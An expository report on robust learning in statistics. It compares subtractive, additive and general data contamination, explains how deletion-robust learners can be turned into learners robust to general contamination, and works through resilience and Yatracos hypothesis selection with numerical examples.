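# Subtractive and general contamination in robust learning: when robustness to one gives robustness to the other

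## What can be done to the data, and what a robust learner promises

Robust learning is the study, within statistics and computer science, of how to learn from partly corrupted data. It dates from work by Peter Huber, John Tukey and others in the 1960s and 1970s. A learner must infer something about the source of its samples even though a small fraction of them are wrong or missing. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025), posing such a problem requires specifying which corruptions can occur, what is known about the clean data, and what the learner should recover.

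The basic forms of corruption are removal, addition and replacement. Removal occurs when the sickest patients in a clinic's blood pressure study never come back for the second reading. A seller who posts invented five-star reviews among the real ones is adding data. An electricity meter with a fault might replace one reading in twenty with a zero. Replacement combines removal and addition, since a true value disappears and a false one takes its place.

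A proof of robustness usually covers one of these forms of contamination, and users then want to know whether the learner is also robust to another. The question of most practical interest is whether a learner proven to cope with deletions also copes with an adversary who can both delete and insert data.

Removals can do more harm than additions when the task is to learn a whole distribution. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that every class of distributions that can be learned from clean data can still be learned after additions, while some classes become unlearnable after removals. For the average of a sample, additions are the greater threat, so protection against removals looks like the weaker protection. Diakonikolas and Kane point out in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of their textbook, that a single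 invented value can move the average arbitrarily far, whereas a deletion moves it much only if the sample already held an extreme value to delete.

### The learning task

In distribution learning, also called density estimation, the learner receives independent samples from an unknown distribution and estimates the entire distribution. This is impossible over an infinite range of outcomes without prior knowledge, so the learner assumes that the distribution belongs to a known class C, such as all Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

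Total variation distance measures how wrong the estimate is. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(p, q) = max over events B of |p(B) − q(B)| = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The second form, half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes x, is easier to compute. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes. If d(p, q) = 0.1, one can draw samples from p and q in pairs so that the two samples in a pair differ only one time in ten, and no other way of pairing makes them differ less often.

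In realizable learning, the data are uncontaminated and come from a member q of C. The class C is realizably learnable if a single learner, given more than n(ε, δ) samples from any q in C, outputs an estimate within ε of q with probability at least 1 − δ, for every accuracy ε and every failure probability δ. The number n(ε, δ) may depend on C but not on q.

When data are contaminated, a learner generally cannot reach arbitrary accuracy, so the guarantee includes a term for the contamination. Let η be the contamination level, the fraction of probability mass that an adversary may remove, add or replace. A class is α-robustly learnable if some learner reaches error at most αη + ε for every ε > 0, given enough samples. More data reduce ε but not αη. With α = 3 and η = 0.05, the learner gets within 0.15 + ε of its target, where ε can be arbitrarily small. With α = 3 and η = 0.4, the bound is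 above 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the distance to the target is never more than 1.

The constant α has to be the same for all contamination levels. Otherwise a learner could meet the definition with an α that grows wherever the problem becomes hard. Robust learnability is a property of the class. A class is robustly learnable if at least one learner meets the definition, so a particular learner may still fail to meet it.

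The definition also makes sense without an adversary. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, real measurements rarely follow a Gaussian exactly, so assuming one is an approximation. The nearest Gaussian then serves as the clean distribution, and η is the distance to it. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning, and *Lecture 15* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026) calls it model misspecification.

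### Three models of contamination

Write q for the clean distribution and p for the one that the learner's samples actually come from.

In additive contamination, p = (1−η)q + ηr, where r can be any distribution. Each sample comes from q with probability 1−η and from r otherwise.

Subtractive contamination removes a fraction η of the mass of q and rescales the rest, giving p = (q − ηr)/(1−η). Here r is the distribution of the removed mass, and ηr can't exceed q anywhere because only mass present in q can be removed. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, describe this as selective censoring. Each sample comes from q, a censor keeps or hides it with a probability that depends on its value, and the learner sees only the samples that are kept.

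In general contamination, the adversary replaces a fraction η of q's mass with mass from an arbitrary distribution s. The result is p = q − ηr + ηs, again with ηr ≤ q everywhere. Equivalently, p is any distribution with d(p, q) ≤ η.

An observed distribution p is an additive contamination of the clean distribution q at level η exactly when p(x) ≥ (1−η)q(x) for every outcome x, because p must still contain q scaled by 1−η. It is a subtractive contamination of q at level η exactly when (1−η)p(x) ≤ q(x) for every x.

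Three outcomes are enough to see the models at work. Let the clean distribution be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and let η = 0.1.

| Model | What the adversary does | Observed distribution | Distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive | Removes 0.1 from the third outcome; dividing by 0.9 restores a total of 1 | (0.556, 0.333, 0.111) | 0.089 |
| Additive | Shrinks everything to nine tenths, then adds 0.1 to the first outcome | (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) | 0.05 |
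| General | Removes 0.1 from the third outcome and adds 0.1 to the first | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 |

Each distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For removal that is (0.056 + 0.033 + 0.089)/2 = 0.089, for addition (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02)/2 = 0.05, and for the combination (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Only the combination reaches the maximum allowed distance, η. Additive contamination moves the distribution by η times the distance between r and q, which is less than η here because r overlaps with q. Removal moves it by η/(1−η) times the distance between q and the removed part. This can't exceed η either, because the subtractive test gives (1−η)p(B) ≤ q(B) for every event B, and hence p(B) − q(B) ≤ ηp(B) ≤ η.

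The distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) fails both quick tests at η = 0.1. Removal alone cannot produce it at this level, because nine tenths of 0.6 is 0.54, which exceeds the clean probability of 0.5. Addition alone cannot produce it either, because the third outcome has probability 0.1 and at least 0.18 of clean mass should remain there. Removal alone would need a level of one sixth, and addition alone would need one half. The additive result (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) also passes the subtractive test. An adversary could have produced it by removing small amounts of all three outcomes, mostly the second and third. The models describe what an adversary can do, and we cannot always tell from the observed distribution which model applies.

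### General contamination as removal followed by addition

In the last row of the table, the smaller of the clean and observed probabilities at each outcome is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which sums to 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 gives (0.556, 0.333, 0.111), the same as the subtractive result in the first row. A mixture of 90% this distribution and 10% the first outcome alone gives the observed probabilities, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Replacing data is therefore equivalent here to subtractive contamination followed by additive contamination.

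This works for any pair of distributions. Suppose d(p, q) = η. The mass by which q exceeds p, summed over the outcomes where it does, equals η, and so does the mass by which p exceeds q elsewhere. What the two have in common therefore totals 1−η. Rescale it and call it the shared part, m. Then

q = (1−η)m + ηr and p = (1−η)m + ηs,

where r is the mass that the adversary removed and s the mass that the adversary added. By the first equation m is a subtractive contamination of q, and by the second p is an additive contamination of m. (If η = 1 nothing is shared, but then no guarantee has any content either.)

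The same arithmetic shows why the guarantee has to contain η. Suppose the learner sees unlimited data from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and knows that η = 0.1. The clean distribution could be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.3, 0), since both are at distance 0.1 from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The two are 0.2 apart, so any answer is at least 0.1 away from one of them. If both belong to the class, no learner can guarantee an error below η against the clean distribution, so α must be at least 1.

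That argument measures error from the clean distribution, as does *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025). Ben-David and colleagues mostly measure it from the observed distribution. The two distributions are at most η apart, so switching between them changes α by at most 1. The choice therefore matters little for whether a guarantee exists, but it does matter when comparing constants across papers.

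With only three outcomes, a learner can count how often each one occurs. With enough samples, these frequencies come as close as one likes to the observed distribution, and so within η + ε of the clean one under any of the three models. The example illustrates the arithmetic but not the difficulty, which begins with rich classes over infinitely many outcomes, where counting is useless and the learner depends on the structure of C.

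### What follows from the definitions alone

Some implications follow directly from the definitions. A class that is α-robustly learnable under general contamination is also α-robustly learnable, with the same α, under additive and under subtractive contamination. This is because both leave p within η of q, and a learner that is robust to general contamination handles every case in that range.

Additive and subtractive robustness each also give realizable learning. An additive adversary can mix the clean distribution with a copy of itself, and a subtractive adversary can remove the same proportion of every outcome. In both cases p = q. The robust guarantee covers this case at every level η, so taking η small enough that αη is negligible beside ε gives the realizable guarantee.

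Ben-David and colleagues call it intuitively true that a class robust to removal and to addition separately is also robust to one followed by the other, but they know of no immediate proof. The obvious attempt fails because the additive guarantee covers only additions to members of C, and after a removal the shared part m is usually no longer in C. Their transfer theorem avoids this obstacle and shows that subtractive robustness of a class suffices for general robustness, though with a larger α.

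### When the adversary acts, and what the learner knows

Everything above concerns an oblivious adversary, who changes the distribution before anyone draws a sample. This adversary may know q and the learner's algorithm in full, but the learner still receives independent draws from a single distribution p. An adaptive adversary looks at the sample and then removes, adds or replaces points.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, distinguish oblivious from adaptive adversaries by the order of "for every corruption" and "with high probability over the sample". Against oblivious adversaries, the learner must succeed for every p close to q, with high probability over the sample from p. Against adaptive ones, the learner must, with high probability over the sample from q, succeed for every corruption of that sample within the budget.

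Their example of the gap is a procedure that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. If an oblivious adversary biases the coin slightly, the chance of acceptance stays near 1 in 100. An adaptive adversary can count the heads, and then needs to alter only one toss to prevent acceptance or at most 50 to force it, which is 0.05% of the data when there are 100,000 tosses. The procedure is artificial, but it shows that a guarantee against oblivious adversaries does not automatically carry over to adaptive ones.

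In the definition of α-robust learning, the learner is not told η, so the same learner must reach αη + ε whatever the true level is. Knowing η can only make the task easier, but the gain is bounded. Ben-David and colleagues, adapting a method of Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, show that if for every η there is a learner built for that level with constant α, then some learner that is not told η achieves the constant 3α.

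The construction tries guesses for η from 0 to 1 in steps of ε/(8α) and runs the learner built for each guess on its own batch of samples. One of the guesses lies just above the true η. Data contaminated at level η also count as contaminated at any higher level, so the learner for that guess produces an estimate within αη + ε/4 of the observed distribution. A standard procedure called hypothesis selection then uses a last batch of samples to choose one estimate from the finite list. The chosen estimate's distance from the observed distribution is at most three times that of the best estimate on the list, plus a small term, which is where the 3 comes from. For α = 3 and ε = 0.1, the method needs about 240 learners.

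In learning, then, not knowing η increases the error by a constant factor. The effect can be worse in hypothesis testing, where the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions on three outcomes for which a vanishingly small relative increase in the contamination level raises the number of samples needed by a polynomial factor. If the tester underestimates the level by a similarly small amount, the test that is optimal for the assumed level can have error probabilities that sum to nearly 1, which is about as bad as a blind guess. A learner can tolerate small misjudgments of the level because its permitted error grows with η, whereas a tester has to meet a fixed error.

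### Names and conventions that differ between texts

Terminology varies between papers, and some of the differences change what a theorem means. Most authors, among them Lechner and colleagues, use "Huber contamination" for the additive model. Hopkins and colleagues give it as another name for strong contamination, in which an adaptive adversary replaces points. A result "under Huber contamination" may therefore concern either the weakest or the strongest adversary in this area. Blanc and colleagues call adaptive replacement "nasty noise", a term from the study of labelled data, where it contrasts with "malicious noise".

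Papers also normalise the contamination level in different ways. Many write it as ε, which denotes accuracy in this report. Vallinayagam and colleagues measure oblivious removal relative to what remains. Their condition is p(x) ≤ (1+ε)q(x), where ε is the contamination level, so η = ε/(1+ε). A level of 0.1 on their scale means a removed fraction of about 0.091, and a removed fraction of 0.1 corresponds to a level of about 0.111. This conversion does not apply to adaptive removal, where they count deleted points as a fraction of the original sample.

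Additions by an adaptive adversary raise a similar problem. Blanc and colleagues let the adversary add nη/(1−η) points to n clean ones, so the added points make up a fraction η of the final sample. Lechner and colleagues let it add ηn points, so η is a fraction of the clean sample. With 900 clean points and η = 0.1, the adversary can add 100 points under the first rule and 90 under the second. The gap is slight for small η but widens as η grows. At η = 0.5, the adversary can add twice as many points under the first rule as under the second.

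## Whether the same algorithm stays robust

If a learner for a class survives deletions, the transfer theorem guarantees that some learner for that class survives general contamination. It does not guarantee that the same learner does. To prove the theorem, Ben-David and colleagues build a new learner that runs the original one on many subsets of the data and picks among the results by hypothesis selection.

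A contrived example shows that a learner robust to deletions can fail under additive contamination. Suppose every distribution in C produces only numbers between 0 and 1, and some learner for C is α-robust to deletions. An altered version of this learner returns a useless answer, "every value is 7", whenever the sample contains a number outside that range. Deleting data never creates such a number, so the altered learner is still α-robust to deletions. But if an adversary adds values of −1 at a level of η = 0.01, a sample of 1,000 contains at least one of them with probability 0.99996, and the learner's error is then 1, the worst possible. By the transfer theorem, some other learner for the same class is robust to general contamination.

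Nobody would write that learner on purpose, but the ordinary sample mean has the same weakness.

### The sample mean under deletion and under addition

Let q have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let an adversary remove a fraction η of its mass. Then q = (1−η)m + ηr, where m is the distribution that remains and r the distribution of the removed mass. Write a for the mean of m minus μ, and b for the mean of r minus μ. Together the two parts average to μ, so

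(1−η)a + ηb = 0, which gives b = −a(1−η)/η.

With η = 0.1, b is nine times as large as a. To move the mean by one unit, the adversary has to remove mass that lies, on average, nine units out on the other side. The variance limits how much mass can lie that far out. The squared distance from μ averages σ² over the whole of q, at least a² within m, and at least b² within r. Therefore

σ² ≥ (1−η)a² + ηb² = a²(1−η)/η, and so |a| ≤ σ√(η/(1−η)).

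Removing a tenth of the mass moves the mean by at most 0.33σ, and removing a hundredth moves it by at most 0.10σ. Some distributions reach the bound. For example, if 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 1, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Deleting all the ones moves the mean to 0, which is a shift of exactly a third of a standard deviation. The same inequality holds for a finite list of numbers, with the list's own mean and standard deviation.

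A shift of 0.1σ is small compared with the spread of the data but can be large compared with the effect a study reports. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of the mean is 0.01σ, so deleting 1% of the data can move the mean by up to ten standard errors. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) gives researchers a way to compute how much their conclusions depend on a few observations. It reports that removing less than 1% of the sample reverses some results from high-profile economics studies, even where the standard errors are small.

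Unlike deletion, adding a single value can move the mean by any amount. For example, if 1,000 values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, deleting any 100 of them moves the mean by at most 0.33, and deleting any one moves it by at most 0.03. Adding one value of 1,000,000 moves the mean to 1,000,000/1,001, or about 999, even though the contamination level is below 0.001. A larger false value would move the mean proportionally further.

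The damage comes from the freedom to choose arbitrary values. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) considers a harmless kind of replacement, in which fresh draws from the same Gaussian replace a random fraction η of the points. For n points in d dimensions with unit variance, the sample mean then moves by only about √(ηd/n), which is about 0.01 for 1,000 one-dimensional points and η = 0.1.

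The mean can still be estimated under general contamination, but this takes an algorithm other than the sample mean. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the median as an example. A single false value, however large, can move the median only to a neighbouring position in the sorted data, and for Gaussian data the median stays accurate even when an adaptive adversary replaces a constant fraction of the points. The trimmed mean also works, and it doesn't need Gaussian data. The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* describes a version that discards the highest and the lowest 2η fraction of the values and averages the rest. When the clean distribution has standard deviation at most σ, the error of this estimator under additions is of order σ√η + σ/√n. The σ√η term has the same order as the bound for the sample mean under deletions.

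### Resilience

The sample mean's stability under deletion can still be used to build an estimator that is robust to additions. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) made this into a general method in *Resilience*. They call a set S of points (numbers or vectors) (ρ, η)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1−η of S has a mean within ρ of μ. A distribution is (ρ, η)-resilient around μ if its mean stays within ρ of μ after conditioning on any event of probability at least 1−η.

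By the inequality above, any distribution with standard deviation σ is resilient around its mean with ρ = σ√(η/(1−η)). For vectors, the same bound holds if the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. The equation for b also shows that resilience is equivalent to a condition on the tails. A distribution is resilient around its mean exactly when, in every direction, the outermost fraction η of its mass averages at most ρ(1−η)/η from the mean. Steinhardt and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

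If two resilient distributions q₁ and q₂ have total variation distance η, their shared part m is a subtractive contamination of each. By resilience, the mean of m is within ρ of the means of both q₁ and q₂, so those two means are at most 2ρ apart. For η = 0.1 and standard deviations of at most σ, this bound is 0.67σ. It can't be improved. Two distributions attain it if both have 90% of their mass at 0 and the remaining 10% is at σ/0.3 in one and at −σ/0.3 in the other. Both then have standard deviation σ, their total variation distance is 0.1, and their means are 0.33σ and −0.33σ.

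An adversary can only move a resilient distribution's mean far by moving a lot of mass or by producing a distribution that is no longer resilient. An algorithm can check for this loss of resilience.

### Searching for a resilient subset

Suppose that n observed points include a set S of (1−η)n clean ones, and that S is resilient at level η/(1−η) with radius ρ. The algorithm searches the observed points for any subset S′ of size (1−η)n that is resilient at the same level and with the same radius, and outputs the centre of S′. Such a subset exists because S qualifies. S and S′ each leave out only ηn of the n points, so they share at least (1−2η)n. The overlap therefore leaves out at most a fraction η/(1−η) of either set. By resilience, the mean of the overlap is within ρ of both centres, so the output is within 2ρ of the centre of S, which is the right answer.

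Steinhardt and colleagues state this for an adversary who adds points and for η below one half. At one half, the adversary can add a shifted copy of the entire clean set, and nothing in the data distinguishes the copy from the original.

Now suppose the adversary replaces ηn of the n clean points with false ones. If every subset of at least (1−2η)n clean points has a mean within ρ of μ, then the remaining (1−η)n clean points are resilient at level η/(1−η) with the same ρ, and the search works as before. The clean sample has to be resilient at level 2η, because the adversary removes a fraction η of it and the search may discard another η. This holds whichever points the adversary removes and adds, even if it chooses them after seeing the sample.

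In the bounds, σ is the standard deviation of the clean points in the data for the search under additions, and of the original clean sample for the search under replacement.

| Situation | General bound | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, deletion | σ√(η/(1−η)) | 0.10σ | 0.33σ |
| Sample mean, addition | none | unlimited | unlimited |
| Two resilient distributions at distance η | 2σ√(η/(1−η)) | 0.20σ | 0.67σ |
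| Resilient subset, addition | 2σ√(η/(1−2η)) | 0.20σ | 0.71σ |
| Resilient subset, replacement | 2σ√(2η/(1−2η)) | 0.29σ | 1.00σ |

In the example with the false value of 1,000,000, the algorithm searches for a subset of 1,000 of the 1,001 points whose mean hardly changes when any one point is deleted. A subset containing the million fails this test, because deleting that point moves the mean by about 1,000. Less extreme false values may end up in the chosen subset, but they do little harm because the subset as a whole is resilient. The algorithm therefore does not need to identify which points are false.

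The error shrinks faster as η falls when the clean data have thinner tails. If the k-th moment is bounded, meaning the average of |x−μ|^k is at most σ^k in every direction, then ρ is of order ση^(1−1/k). Leaving constants aside, at η = 0.01 this gives 0.1σ for k = 2 and about 0.03σ for k = 4. In d dimensions, Steinhardt and colleagues need about d^1.5/η + d/η² samples for this, though they expected the power 1.5 to be an artefact of their proof. These errors don't grow with d, unlike those of many simpler repairs.

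The drawback is running time, because the search may have to try a large share of the roughly 10^140 ways of choosing 900 points out of 1,000. When the clean points have bounded variance, Steinhardt and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order σ√η. Kamath describes the idea behind such algorithms for Gaussian data with unit variance in every direction. If no direction in the contaminated data has suspiciously large variance, the plain average is already close to the true mean. Otherwise, the algorithm removes the points that lie far out along such a direction and checks again. It finally outputs a sample mean, which a single false point could ruin in unchecked data but which is safe once the data have passed the variance check.

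### Beyond the mean

The common-part argument relies on few properties of the mean, and *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) extends it to other tasks, including regression and covariance estimation. Its estimator picks, from a family of resilient distributions, the one nearest to the observed data. The clean distribution belongs to the family and lies within η of the observed one, so the nearest member is also within η of the observed distribution and therefore within 2η of the clean one. This is why the level is doubled in the last row of the table.

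For a general task they replace "the mean hardly moves" with two requirements on a distribution p:

- The best answer for p must also do well on whatever remains after deleting a fraction η of p.
- Any answer that does well on what remains must also do well on p.

If two such distributions are close enough, the best answer for one does well on their shared part, and therefore on the other. For means, the second requirement follows from the first by the triangle inequality, so a single condition was enough.

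Regression shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose a predictor equals 0 in 95% of cases and ±1 in the rest, and the outcome depends on it linearly, with no noise. At η = 0.05, an adversary can delete every case in which the predictor is nonzero. Every slope then fits the remaining data perfectly, including the true one, so the first requirement holds. But most of these slopes predict the full data badly. Zhu and colleagues exclude such predictors by limiting the fourth moment relative to the square of the second, in every direction. Under this condition, and if the noise has a bounded fourth moment, the excess prediction error is proportional to η once the sample is large enough. Earlier work had achieved only √η under the same assumptions.

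Finite samples are difficult to handle because a list of n points and a continuous distribution are always at total variation distance 1. One of Zhu and colleagues' solutions is to compare distributions only by how often they exceed a threshold in each direction. Two distributions that are close in this weaker sense may have no large shared part, but deletion still bounds the gap between their means. If we delete the top η from the distribution with the higher mean and the bottom η from the other, the means of what is left meet or cross. Each deletion moves its mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart.

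### Heavy tails: a guarantee that does carry over

By contrast, an algorithm's guarantee under contamination carries over to heavy-tailed data without any change to the algorithm. Heavy-tailed samples are clean, but their distribution is only assumed to have finite variance, so extreme values occur naturally and occasionally ruin an estimate. The aim is to keep the probability of such a failure, δ, very small. With n samples and standard deviation σ, the sample mean's error can be as large as about σ/√(nδ), while the best estimators achieve about σ√(log(1/δ)/n). For δ = 0.001, these errors are roughly 32 and 2.6 times σ/√n.

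Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, proved that any deterministic estimator robust to an adaptive adversary also handles heavy-tailed data. If the estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 0.9 when the adversary may change a fraction η < 0.1 of the n sample points, then with the same settings it gives an acceptable answer on clean data with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−η²n).

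The proof measures the distance between two datasets by the number of entries in which they differ. A dataset is safe if the estimator succeeds on it and on every dataset within distance ηn of it. By assumption, a random dataset is safe with probability at least 0.9. A classical concentration theorem then shows that a random dataset lies within distance ηn of a safe one, except with probability at most 2exp(−η²n). The estimator succeeds on every dataset within that distance, by the definition of safe. With η = 0.05 and n = 4,000, the bound on the failure rate falls from one in ten to less than one in ten thousand.

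The estimator must be deterministic because one that fails at random 5% of the time could satisfy the assumption but not the conclusion. For the mean, the error that counts as acceptable includes a term of order σ√η, which does not shrink as n grows, so the guarantee is optimal only when the target failure probability is exponentially small in n. In that regime, Cherapanamjeri and Lee obtain the result for mean estimation, covariance estimation and linear regression.

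An algorithm that is robust to subtractive contamination need not be robust to general contamination. The median of means, an estimator for heavy-tailed data, splits the sample into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. With 1,000 points in 20 batches of 50, it stays accurate despite a few natural extremes. But if 5% of the points are false and enormous, about 92% of the batches contain at least one of them, and the median of the averages is worthless. More batches would help here, so the example alone does not rule out a general repair.

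Cherapanamjeri and Lee show that simple preprocessing cannot make every optimal heavy-tailed estimator robust to adversarial contamination. They construct an estimator that shifts its answer in proportion to a measure of the sample's spread. It is still optimal for heavy-tailed data because extreme values in natural samples thin out fast enough to keep this measure small, but an adversary can inflate the measure with a block of distant points. The estimator is artificial, built to test every possible preprocessing step. If a procedure cleans adversarial data with η = 0.1 well enough for any optimal heavy-tailed estimator to succeed on the result, then at least 99% of the points it passes on must have a mean close to the true one and a small variance. Corrupted data guarantee this for only about 90% of the points, so the preprocessing has to do most of the robust estimation itself.

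### A test with one extreme point

A quick way to check whether an algorithm with a guarantee against deletions shares the sample mean's weakness is to run it on a clean dataset, again after adding one extreme point, and a third time after making that point ten times more extreme. With the 1,000 values used earlier, the sample mean goes from 0 to 999 to about 9,990, while the median hardly moves when the point is added and stays the same when the point becomes more extreme. If the output keeps growing with the added point, the algorithm has no useful guarantee against general contamination at any level that allows even one false point in the sample. For an algorithm that outputs a whole distribution, the added point should lie where no member of the class puts any mass. Such a point would have exposed the learner that answers "every value is 7".

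An algorithm that fails this test is not robust to general contamination, but one that passes may not be either. The median of means, for example, passes with one false point but fails with fifty. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that in high dimensions an adversary can do damage without using extreme values. Gaussian points in 400 dimensions, with unit variance in each, typically lie about 20 units from their mean. An algorithm that discards everything beyond 25 units and averages the rest therefore ignores the absurd point. But if 5% of the data are false points placed 20 units out, all in the same direction, the algorithm keeps them, and its answer is off by 0.05 × 20 = 1, or one standard deviation. A second run of the test should therefore make a fraction η of the data false points, all placed in the same direction at a typical distance from the mean.

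## How to turn a learner that survives deletions into one that survives general contamination

Ben-David and colleagues' transfer theorem states that if a class is α-robustly learnable under subtractive contamination, it is (2α+4)-robustly learnable under general contamination. To prove it, they build a new learner that uses a deletion-robust learner as a component, which can be one that fails the test with one extreme point. The printed proof doesn't establish the constant 2α+4, but it does show that some finite constant exists, and a better method of hypothesis selection gives an even smaller one.

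### The procedure

The observed distribution is p = (1−η)m + ηs, where m is the shared part and s is the mass that the adversary added. Imagine a hidden coin behind each observed point. With probability 1−η the point is a draw from m, and otherwise it is a draw from s. The points from m are then independent draws from a subtractive contamination of the clean distribution q, and the deletion-robust learner can handle such data. But it can't see the coins, so it doesn't know which points these are. The procedure gets around this by trying every possibility:

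1. Split the data at random into a candidate sample and a much larger selection sample.
2. Run the deletion-robust learner on every subset of the candidate sample, and keep each output as a candidate.
3. Choose the candidate that best fits the selection sample.

A candidate sample of 20 points, two of them false, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets, and one of these is exactly the 18 points from m. The learner may return nonsense on most of the other subsets, but this does no harm as long as step 3 can pick out a good candidate. The contrived learner that answers "every value is 7" also becomes useful again, because some subsets contain no number outside its range.

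The argument works only because the hidden coins do not depend on the values of the points. If an adversary sees the sample before choosing which points to remove, the surviving points may not be independent draws from m, so the learner's guarantee no longer applies.

The subset from m also has to be large enough for the deletion-robust learner. With the usual selection method, the final error bound is 3(α+1)η + ε. Once η reaches one third, this bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. So the procedure only has to work for η below one third, where roughly two thirds or more of the candidate sample comes from m.

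### Choosing among the candidates

Step 3 is an instance of hypothesis selection. Continuous candidates are all at total variation distance 1 from any finite sample, so picking the candidate with the smallest distance from the data cannot distinguish between them.

Yannis Yatracos published a way out in 1985, which is to compare the candidates with the data only on events where the candidates disagree with each other. For two candidates qᵢ and qⱼ, the Yatracos set is

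Aᵢⱼ = {x : qᵢ(x) ≥ qⱼ(x)},

the set of outcomes to which qᵢ gives at least as much probability as qⱼ. No event separates the two candidates more, so the difference between their probabilities for this set equals their total variation distance. For each candidate, the method finds the largest gap, over all Yatracos sets, between the probability that the candidate gives to the set and the fraction of the selection sample that falls in it. It then chooses the candidate whose largest gap is smallest. Statisticians call this the minimum distance estimate.

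Suppose the clean distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an adversary adds the value 10 at a level of η = 0.1. The candidates are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 3. For two such Gaussians the Yatracos set is everything on one side of the midpoint between their means, so there are three events to check. (The opposite sides have the same gaps.)

| Event | Fraction of sample | Mean 0 | Mean 1 | Mean 3 |
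|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Below 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Below 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Largest gap | | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The method chooses the correct candidate, with mean 0. The average of the observed data is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so a learner that matched the sample mean would have chosen the candidate with mean 1. Moving the false value from 10 to 1,000,000 would not change the table.

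A list of k candidates has at most k² Yatracos sets, and the selection sample has to estimate all their probabilities at once. The number of points this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. A candidate sample of n₁ points produces 2^n₁ candidates, so this logarithm is at most proportional to n₁, and the selection sample can have a finite size that does not depend on p. The two samples have to be separate because the candidates, and therefore the Yatracos sets, depend on the candidate sample, so frequencies in that sample would not be an independent check.

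### Following the error through the proof

Let q* be the learner's output on the subset that comes from m, and let q̂ be the candidate the method chooses. The table leaves out the sampling errors, which add up to less than ε when both samples are large enough. The last column uses α = 3 and η = 0.02.

| Step | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from m to q* | αη | 0.06 |
| Distance from p to q* | (α+1)η | 0.08 |
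| Largest gap between q̂ and the selection sample | (α+1)η | 0.08 |
| Distance from q* to q̂ | 2(α+1)η | 0.16 |
| Distance from p to q̂ | 3(α+1)η | 0.24 |

The bound on the distance from m to q* is the deletion-robust learner's guarantee. Since p and m are at most η apart, q* is within (α+1)η of p, so its gap on any Yatracos set is at most (α+1)η. The chosen candidate q̂ minimizes the largest gap over the list, so its largest gap is also at most (α+1)η. On every Yatracos set, the probabilities under q* and q̂ are therefore both within (α+1)η of the same frequency, and so within 2(α+1)η of each other. One of those sets is the event on which q* and q̂ differ most, so their total variation distance is at most 2(α+1)η. The triangle inequality then gives the last line.

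This bound measures the error from the observed distribution p. The error from the clean distribution q has the same bound, because q is within η of m, m is within αη of q*, and q* is within 2(α+1)η of q̂, which adds up to 3(α+1)η. The bound against p also stays the same if the deletion guarantee refers to q rather than to m, what remains of q after the deletions, because q* is then within αη of q, which is within η of p.

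### The published constant

The minimum distance estimate thus gives a constant of 3α+3, while the theorem's constant is 2α+4. Since 3α+3 is at most 2α+4 only when α ≤ 1, the argument above proves the theorem for those values of α but not for larger ones.

The printed proof of Ben-David and colleagues ends with the bound (2α+4)η + ε + d(p, q*). The theorem would follow only if d(p, q*) were zero, but it can be as large as (α+1)η. An earlier line also adds 2(α+2)η and η to get (2α+3)η, when the sum is (2α+5)η. With both errors corrected, the proof gives a bound of (3α+7)η + ε. The proof also compares the selection sample with m, although the sample comes from p. It does this twice, adding 2η each time, so comparing the sample directly with p lowers the bound by 4η. The version presented at NeurIPS 2023 ends with the same d(p, q*) term as the 2024 revision.

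The qualitative result holds regardless, because a class counts as robustly learnable if some finite constant works, and 3α+3 is finite whenever α is.

### Why selection multiplies the error by 3, and how to get 2

The factor 3 comes from a weakness of the minimum distance estimate. An example with only four outcomes shows it, where p is the observed distribution and the list has two candidates.

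| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed distribution p | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Candidate 1 is at distance 0.11 from p and candidate 2 is at distance 0.29. The method compares them only on the event "A or B", where candidate 1 has at least as much probability as candidate 2 (the complementary event gives the same gaps). The observed probability of this event is 0.60, while candidate 1 gives it 0.71 and candidate 2 gives it 0.51. The gaps are 0.11 and 0.09, so the method chooses candidate 2, which is 2.6 times as far from p as candidate 1. Candidate 2 puts almost a fifth of its mass on outcome D, which does not occur, but the method does not detect this because it uses only the total probability of "C or D".

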